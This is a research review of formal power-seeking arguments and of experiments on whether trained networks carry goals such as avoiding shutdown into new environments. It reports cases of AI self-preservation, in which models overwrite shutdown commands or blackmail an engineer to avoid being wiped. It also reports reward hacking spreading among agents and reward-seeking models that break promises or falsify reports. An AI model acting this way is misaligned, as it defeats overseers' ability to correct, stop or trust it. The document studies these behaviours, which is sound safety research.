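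All of this assumes that the network represents running in the same way everywhere. A network might instead have one feature for running in familiar environments and another for running in unfamiliar ones. Training would then leave the second feature's weight unconstrained, which would restore part of the freedom that Krakovna and Kramar's argument requires. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks form a single feature for both kinds of environment.

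### Whether training could have produced the permuted goals

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad objects to permutation arguments in general because an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. What is true of most permutations therefore matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

Thorstad's example is a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which Thorstad values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping these values describes someone who mildly enjoys robbery and regards helping as terrible. Some people may have such values, but it isn't plausible that a different upbringing could easily have given them to Thorstad. If blackmail and murder are added as options, helping is the best choice in only 6 of the 24 possible orderings of the values, but having these extra options hardly makes a person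 more likely to commit a crime.

This objection was aimed at the 2021 theorems, which contain no model of learning. Krakovna and Kramar can answer it better than Turner and colleagues could. The permuted goals they count all make the agent's actual behaviour in training optimal, so the training data can't rule any of them out. Their argument also doesn't require knowing which goal the agent learned, as long as most of the goals compatible with training agree about shutdown. Trained networks do sometimes pursue a compatible goal that nobody intended, as in CoinRun.

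But goals that fit the data equally well need not be equally likely. Thorstad calls the assumption of a random draw "Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward" and rejects it with another example. Someone who has learned not to steal comes across an unattended albino snake, an animal they have never seen before. If training constrained goals only in the situations it contained, a goal that favours taking the snake would be as likely as its counterpart that favours walking away. Thorstad argues that networks instead learn general features, such as what counts as theft, and that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. The same should hold for requests to shut down, especially urgent ones that come with good reasons.

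The training-compatible approach still works if there is some bias towards the intended goal. Suppose each goal that favours shutdown is at most k times as likely as each of the n goals that the exchanges produce from it. The counting argument then gives a probability of at least n/(n + k) that the agent avoids shutdown, again leaving out ties. For k = 100, this bound is about 2% when n = 2 and 91% when n = 1,000. Enough recurrent states can therefore outweigh a strong bias, provided the bias doesn't grow with the number of states.

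The example of the old lady suggests that it does grow, because adding more crimes to the list seems to divide a small probability among more options instead of increasing the total. In the feature example, no finite k is large enough, because the exchanged goals have a probability of zero. The disagreement is largely about whether a network values each unfamiliar state separately or values a few features that many states share. The second seems much more plausible for networks that learn from varied data, so n/(n + 1) is a poor estimate of how likely they are to avoid shutdown.

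Such networks might still avoid shutdown. Features can carry an unwanted tendency into a new environment as easily as a wanted one, and in two rows of the table above they make continuing more likely than it would be without training. Thorstad accepts that models sometimes fail in unfamiliar situations, and that current training may include too little experience with shutdown requests. But Thorstad points out that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem provides no evidence for this concern, since the predicted behaviour under the random draw would be the same however much experience the agent had in other states.

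### Reward as a training signal

A more basic doubt is whether a reward function is the right way to describe what a network learns. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) concerns policy-gradient training, in which the reward only determines how strongly the algorithm adjusts the network towards or away from the actions the agent took. The network can improve without representing the reward or wanting it.

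Turner's essay defines a *reward optimizer* by its choices. Such an agent would reliably choose to receive the reward for eating pizza without eating any over eating the pizza without receiving the reward. High scores in training don't show that an agent is a reward optimizer, because in training the pizza and the reward normally come together. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, similarly cautions in a footnote that reward affects how a network generalises but doesn't ensure that it keeps optimising reward outside its training distribution.

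Turner later limited the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of planning with a model of the environment. An algorithm that plans by predicting the reward of each possible action does use reward as its target when it acts. The writer gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, which asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the dispute.

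Krakovna and Kramar accept part of Turner's point, since they assume only that the agent learns some reward function, not necessarily the one it was trained on. Their proof doesn't require the network to store a list of rewards, only to act as if it were maximising a reward function. This requirement is very weak, because a reward function that is 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal. Every possible agent therefore acts as if it had at least one compatible goal. The prediction about shutdown comes from the random draw, and Turner's account of training gives no reason to expect a random draw.

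For example, a model may have learned to call a shutdown tool whenever a user asks it to. In a new environment with the same tool and a similar request, it might call the tool again without comparing the value of stopping with the value of continuing. Another model may have learned never to stop before its task is finished, and it might ignore the request, also without comparing these values. Each model's behaviour would depend on which responses training had reinforced and whether the network treated the new request like those in training, and permuting the rewards of unvisited states changes neither of these.

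## Experiments on networks trained in many environments

Whether training in one environment constrains a network's behaviour in another therefore depends on whether the network uses shared features for both. Researchers have studied both features and behaviour, but so far the evidence about behaviour is much stronger.

### Common features for different environments

In much of the research on training one network for several tasks, the tasks share a set of states. Guo and Moothedath (2026), in *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks with the same states, actions and transition probabilities but different rewards, which is the only kind of variation the 2021 theorems allow. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the transitions vary too, but assumes that all tasks share their actions and typically their states. When the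 agent gets no description of its task, it has to infer the task from what happens, as in a hidden-label mixture.

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, removed the common list. They trained a small three-layer transformer to find a hidden reward in 5 × 5 grids. All the grids had the same layout, but the reward's position and the ten random numbers that represented each cell changed from grid to grid. The network received a record of an exploratory walk through a new grid and had to give the best action from a given cell. Two such grids have the same structure under different names, like environment 1 and its twin.

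Fang and Rajan then compared the network's internal activity across 100 grids that it had not trained on. After a very short walk, the activity was much the same for every cell. After longer walks, cells in the same position in different grids produced more similar activity than cells in different positions, although the training objective did not require this. The network had learned the kind of correspondence between grids that a modeller has to supply in the proofs. Cells containing the reward also produced similar activity across grids, wherever the reward was.

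In a second set of tasks, the researchers trained the network on branching mazes of varying shape and tested it on full binary trees with seven levels. Activity again matched across 50 test mazes, most strongly near the root and the ends of the branches and least in between. But the researchers compared grids only with grids, and full trees only with full trees. These comparisons leave open the harder question of whether the network would match the forks of environments 1 and 2, which have different numbers of exits.

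The network also learned from examples of optimal actions, not from reinforcement, and it doesn't seem to have chosen actions by comparing the values of states. In the mazes, Fang and Rajan could read a state's value from the network's activity only within two or three steps of the reward, and they found no sign of step-by-step planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does report planning inside agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, but leaves open whether agents learn to plan in environments generally. An agent presumably needs some ability to plan ahead to keep options open for later use, unless it has learned to do so as a routine.

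The closest result for language models concerns predictions of success. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small probe to predict from a model's internal activity, before the model began its answer, whether the answer would be correct. The probe needed less than 1% of the neurons in a layer. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, probes trained on three different sets of questions identified many of the same neurons, with overlap well above chance.

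They also switched off the top 1% of these neurons in one layer of a smaller Qwen model, using a probe trained only on mathematics:

| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC (reasoning) | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions (factual recall) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

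Switching off the same number of random neurons in that layer left accuracy on MATH500 roughly unchanged. Xu and colleagues call the result preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with neurons that are unusually active for other reasons.

Even at face value, this result does not establish a shared goal. The question sets all have the same dynamics, since every action just adds a token to the text, so they are not separate environments in that sense. The probe also predicts how likely the model is to succeed, which a model could represent without having success as a goal. That prediction corresponds to the value of a state under a given reward, while the goals in the theorems are the rewards themselves.

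There is some evidence that a feature shared across environments affects behaviour during reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's findings that Claude Fable 5 represents environments that are easy to cheat in differently from those that aren't, and that this distinction grew over training. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model's activity away from its representation of the grader, the process that scores its attempts, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. So this network seems to have a shared representation of how it is scored across environments. None of these studies looked for a shared representation of being shut down, the feature that matters most for the running example.

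### Power-seeking in finished models

Several groups have instead tested released models for the behaviours that the theorems are meant to explain. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) put frontier language models in charge of a simulated Linux system and looked for self-preservation, increasing autonomy, resource acquisition, modification of the environment and strategic concealment. After using human annotations to correct the automated judge's errors, they estimated a power-seeking rate of between 0 and about 5% for each model. They detected power-seeking every time they explicitly prompted models to seek power, so the low rates probably aren't due to an insensitive test. Gaming the specification and resisting changes to the assigned goal were more pronounced problems.

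Only some of this concerns what Turner and colleagues proved. Avoiding shutdown is close to their result about terminal states, but Thorstad points out that they offered the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources as a conjecture, without extended argument. A model that never hoards computing power is therefore not a counterexample to the theorems. A low rate of self-preservation isn't one either, because the benchmark measures how often it occurs across attempts, while the theorems concern how many goals favor it. A thousand attempts by one model may all reflect a single learned goal, and a handful of models provides only a very small, non-random sample of goals.

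The circumstances in which models break rules are more informative. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes tasks in realistic software environments where violating a policy would help the model finish. Violations were rare overall, but making them more useful or indispensable to the task increased them more than raising the stakes or adding existential framing to the prompt. The study found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. A model with a strong general aim of surviving should arguably have reacted more to the existential framing, unless it recognised the framing as a test.

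Shutdown tests can be interpreted in more than one way. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes an experiment in which models were asked to shut down partway through a series of maths problems. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even after explicit instructions not to. This could reflect a preference for staying in operation. It could equally reflect a preference for finishing the task, or a routine of removing whatever blocks the next step, since a model has to keep running to finish most training tasks. Without versions of the same model from before and after reinforcement learning, the experiment also can't show where the behaviour came from.

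### Habits that carry over

A model may continue in a new environment because it is repeating a response that worked before, or because it is pursuing a result that continuing brings about. If continuing no longer leads to that result, a model pursuing the result will choose a different action, while one repeating a learned response will still continue. This distinction matters because the theorems are about agents whose choices follow the rewards when those rewards move from one outcome to another.

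Cheating gives the clearest data on whether behavior carries over from one task to another, because developers can detect it automatically. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 2026). The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only forbidden code could pass it. Some could see a record of what their teammates had submitted. In one experiment, agents moved on to a second problem with an empty record. On that problem, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty.

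This carry-over depended heavily on what the agents could still read. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, 30% of agents were cheating by the later rounds of the first problem. None of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated in any condition and reported the faulty test instead.

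These experiments involved no training, since every model's weights were fixed. The first problem influenced the second through the conversation. If a state is the text the model receives, the states of the second problem contained all of the first, so the two problems were successive stages of one environment. Vaid's results are good evidence that a single cheat can spread among working agents, but they provide very little evidence about a network whose training environments have nothing in common.

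*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) built an environment in which models learn to cheat through reinforcement learning, then measured their misalignment on other evaluations, averaging over four or five separate training runs per condition. Learning to cheat increased misalignment on those evaluations. Training in environments that were robust against cheating reduced it, and so did *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt permits or requests the cheat.

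The model can learn the same cheat whether or not the prompt permits it, but it behaves worse elsewhere if it learned the cheat as a violation. This difference is hard to explain if only a tendency to repeat certain actions carries over. Something more general that the model associates with breaking a rule seems to carry over too. This doesn't establish that the model learned a goal, because nobody showed that the models were pursuing the same result in the other evaluations.

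### Good behaviour from distant training

The same question arises for the behaviour that developers want. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in three fictional dilemmas. One of these tests shutdown avoidance, among other things. A model whose assigned goal is to serve American interests learns from emails that the company is about to wipe it, and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. It can accept the decision or blackmail the engineer. The other two dilemmas tempt the model to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime.

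Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three dilemmas:

| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with responses that reason about ethics and values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
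| An AI advises *users* on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the last set worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test, even though its examples contain no tools and no threat to the AI, and the person facing the dilemma is the user. It also did better on a separate automated audit of the model's behaviour, where training on the similar dilemmas brought little improvement. A habit of sending or not sending a particular kind of email can't explain these results, since the advice examples contain no emails to send.

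Most of these experiments trained models to imitate good examples, but one used reinforcement learning. Its original training environments were chats in which a user made a harmful request. The researchers left the user's message unchanged but added longer, more varied system prompts and definitions of tools that were never useful for the request. Models trained on a mix that included these versions improved slightly but significantly faster on the dilemmas. The added tools presumably made the chats look more like the situations in which the model later had to act. Of these studies, this one comes closest to changing how much the training environments resemble the test environment, but it also changed the variety of the training data.

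In further experiments, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. A smaller model trained on constitutional documents before reinforcement learning in harmlessness environments also behaved better afterward than it would have without them. Because the model was trained on the documents before reinforcement learning began, they can't have worked by rewarding any particular action.

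Kutasov and colleagues think the original blackmail occurred because the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats, didn't cover situations where the model acts through tools. They think the model fell back on expectations from its pretraining, including science fiction about AIs. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If they are right, the safety training left some behavior undetermined, as Krakovna and Kramar's proof requires. But that behavior then came from particular expectations about AIs learned in pretraining. A random draw over rewards would poorly represent this process, even though the resulting model sometimes resisted being wiped.

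In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues demonstrate the same dependence with better controls. They trained models on documents about a Model Spec, a statement of how a model should behave, and then gave them identical alignment training. Models could end up with different values depending on which Spec the documents discussed, so the alignment training was compatible with more than one set of values.

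However, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post describes a team's research plans, not a controlled experiment, but one of Kutasov and colleagues' findings illustrates the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on dilemmas similar to the test, reached a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

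Alignment training can therefore change behavior in very different situations yet fail to change it in moderately different ones, and surface resemblance is a poor predictor of which will happen. This is a problem for proofs that rely on a distance between environments, because the advice chats would be far from the blackmail scenario under almost any metric based on matching states. It is also a problem for proofs that give each environment separate rewards, because under them the advice chats should have made no difference.

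### A goal that carries over

None of these results shows that a goal caused the behaviour. Reading a model's reasoning might help, but models can act on reasons they don't write down, and Lindsey notes that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Højmark and colleagues therefore tested for a goal by changing what models believed would satisfy it.

Højmark and colleagues looked for the goal of *reward-seeking*, doing what the grader is believed to reward. In ordinary training this is hard to distinguish from doing what the developer wants, because the grader usually rewards that. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style, such as single quotation marks, and users preferred the alternative. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped.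 If each copy uses the style that the grader prefers in its documents, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

Write R for the rate at which a model uses single quotes. The measure is

logit R(grader wants single, users want double) − logit R(grader wants double, users want single),

where logit R is the logarithm of R/(1 − R). A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. On this scale, a change from 50% to 73% counts for about as much as one from 90% to 96%, so a style that a model already uses nearly all the time can still register a shift.

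They first tried the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority: the grader, users or the developer's leadership. It identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader in three of the four evaluations, probably because the original model already did.

They then applied it to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and both directions, and evaluated them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, copies of later checkpoints sided more with the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but results were mixed on the other two. Choices between authorities other than the grader changed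 comparatively little, so the increase was not simply due to later checkpoints absorbing documents better.

A further experiment replaced coding styles with honesty. A model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it could complete its task only by using it. The documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse:

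| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint showed a similarly large gap on another task, which involved falsifying a regulatory report.

This experiment comes closer than any other here to testing a condition of the retargetability theorem. Exchanging the grader's preferences swaps two outcomes, and Turner and Tadepalli's first condition requires the swap to change which outcome is more likely. The late checkpoint meets this condition because it usually breaks its promise under one belief about the grader's preferences and usually keeps it under the other. The early checkpoint usually keeps its promise under both, so it doesn't meet the condition. By this standard, reinforcement learning made the model retargetable through its beliefs about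 the grader.

The experiment doesn't produce a majority, though, because it compares one outcome with one other. The theorem predicts a tendency only when one side has more outcomes. The researchers also swapped beliefs after training, whereas the analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge* permutes the reward used in training. A network that follows whatever it believes the grader wants might have learned to do so under almost any reward function.

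Højmark and colleagues also tested models that an outside group had trained to cheat on coding tests. They measured how often these models adopted the grader's preferred way of building lists on short Python tasks unrelated to cheating. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points before the training to 86 after it for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Learning only a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, should not change how a model writes lists. The models seem to have learned something more like a goal along with the cheating, though much more weakly in Kimi K2.5.

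*Shallow Beliefs* used invented documents to try to prevent cheating from spreading into wider misalignment. The models appeared to have adopted the intended belief, but later training still had its usual effect, so beliefs implanted this way may be shallower than they look. This concern applies less to Højmark and colleagues, who measured behaviour with no further training after the documents and compared checkpoints trained on the same documents.

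Their results also bear on Turner's doubt that networks learn to seek reward. Under their definition, a model is reward-seeking only if its beliefs about the grader guide its actions. The late o3 checkpoint meets that definition, at least on these coding and honesty tasks.

Approval by a grader can occur in every training environment, whatever its states, so it is a natural candidate for a shared outcome set. But wanting approval doesn't by itself favour staying in operation, since a model that believes the grader rewards prompt shutdown should shut down promptly. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that want approval for its own sake from models that want it to avoid modification or gain influence later, but their measure can't separate the two. Only the second kind would be seeking power in the theorems' sense.

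### A test that varies the overlap

No published study appears to vary how much the environments' state spaces overlap while also measuring power-seeking. Research on shared representations mostly measures performance, and research on power-seeking mostly tests finished models whose training environments are not public. An experiment that does both could be small.

The experiment would use networks trained from scratch, because a pretrained language model already has common features for anything that people call shutting down. Each environment would start with two buttons. One leads to shutdown, and the other leads to a choice of several running outcomes, as in environments 1 and 2. After shutdown the buttons do nothing, but in a running outcome the agent can still move between two positions. A network could therefore recognise shutdown by what happens afterwards, even if shutdown looked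 different every time.

As in Fang and Rajan's grids, each state would appear as a list of random numbers. Overlap is the share of matching states that have the same numbers in every environment, and it would vary from none to all. Everything else would stay fixed, including the number of environments, their structure and the amount of training. Before acting in a new environment, the network would receive a record of an exploratory walk with the rewards removed, which would show what each action does but not which outcome scores best.

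One group of networks would be trained in environments where shutdown is always the best outcome, and another in environments where the best outcome is always a running one. Suppose each new environment has one shutdown outcome and three running ones, and shares no states with the training environments. If each state has its own reward, and the rewards for new states are in effect drawn independently from a uniform distribution after training, about three quarters of each group should keep running. If the networks instead rely on features that the old and new states have in common, the first group should mostly shut down and the second should mostly keep running. The gap between the groups would show how much these features make up for the lack of shared states.

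Each trained network has to count as one observation, because repeated attempts by the same network reveal only one goal. With 50 networks in each group, the standard error of each group's share would be at most about seven percentage points, small enough to detect a large gap between groups.

A third group would learn to keep options open. Its rewards change at every attempt, and the network sees them only after its first move. If the rewards are independent and uniform, the best first move is then the one that leaves more outcomes available. During training, the same button always continues and always leaves more outcomes. Three new environments would then show what these networks had learned:

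| New environment | Habit of pressing that button | Goal of staying in operation | Strategy of keeping options open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button continues, to three outcomes; shutdown has one | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Button continues, to one outcome; shutdown offers three power-saving modes | Continues | Continues | Shuts down |
| Buttons exchanged; three running outcomes, one shutdown outcome | Shuts down | Continues | Continues |

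Most existing tests resemble the first row, where all three explanations predict the same behaviour.

To test the claim about *most* reward functions, researchers would also have to permute the training rewards. If one environment has one shutdown outcome and three outcomes in which the agent keeps running, four distinct rewards can be assigned to them in 24 ways, and an optimal agent avoids shutdown in 18. Researchers could train a network on each assignment, keeping the rewards in all the other environments fixed, and count how many networks avoid shutdown. If the other environments had taught the networks to shut down everywhere, the count would fall below 18, and the retargetability theorem's first condition might fail. Repeating the experiment at each level of overlap would show whether sharing states makes that failure more likely.

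Researchers could also examine the same networks' internal activity. If shutdown produces similar activity in environments that look nothing alike, researchers could find the neurons responsible in one environment, disable them, and see whether the network's choices change in another. Xu and colleagues did this for question sets, but not for actions with lasting consequences.

A version for language models would be less controlled but closer to practice. Researchers could rename tools, change file formats and reword the shutdown notice, while keeping the options that each action leaves open the same. Overlap would never reach zero, because pretraining links the different wordings, so researchers would need to run the same tests before and after reinforcement learning and count only the change as carry-over.
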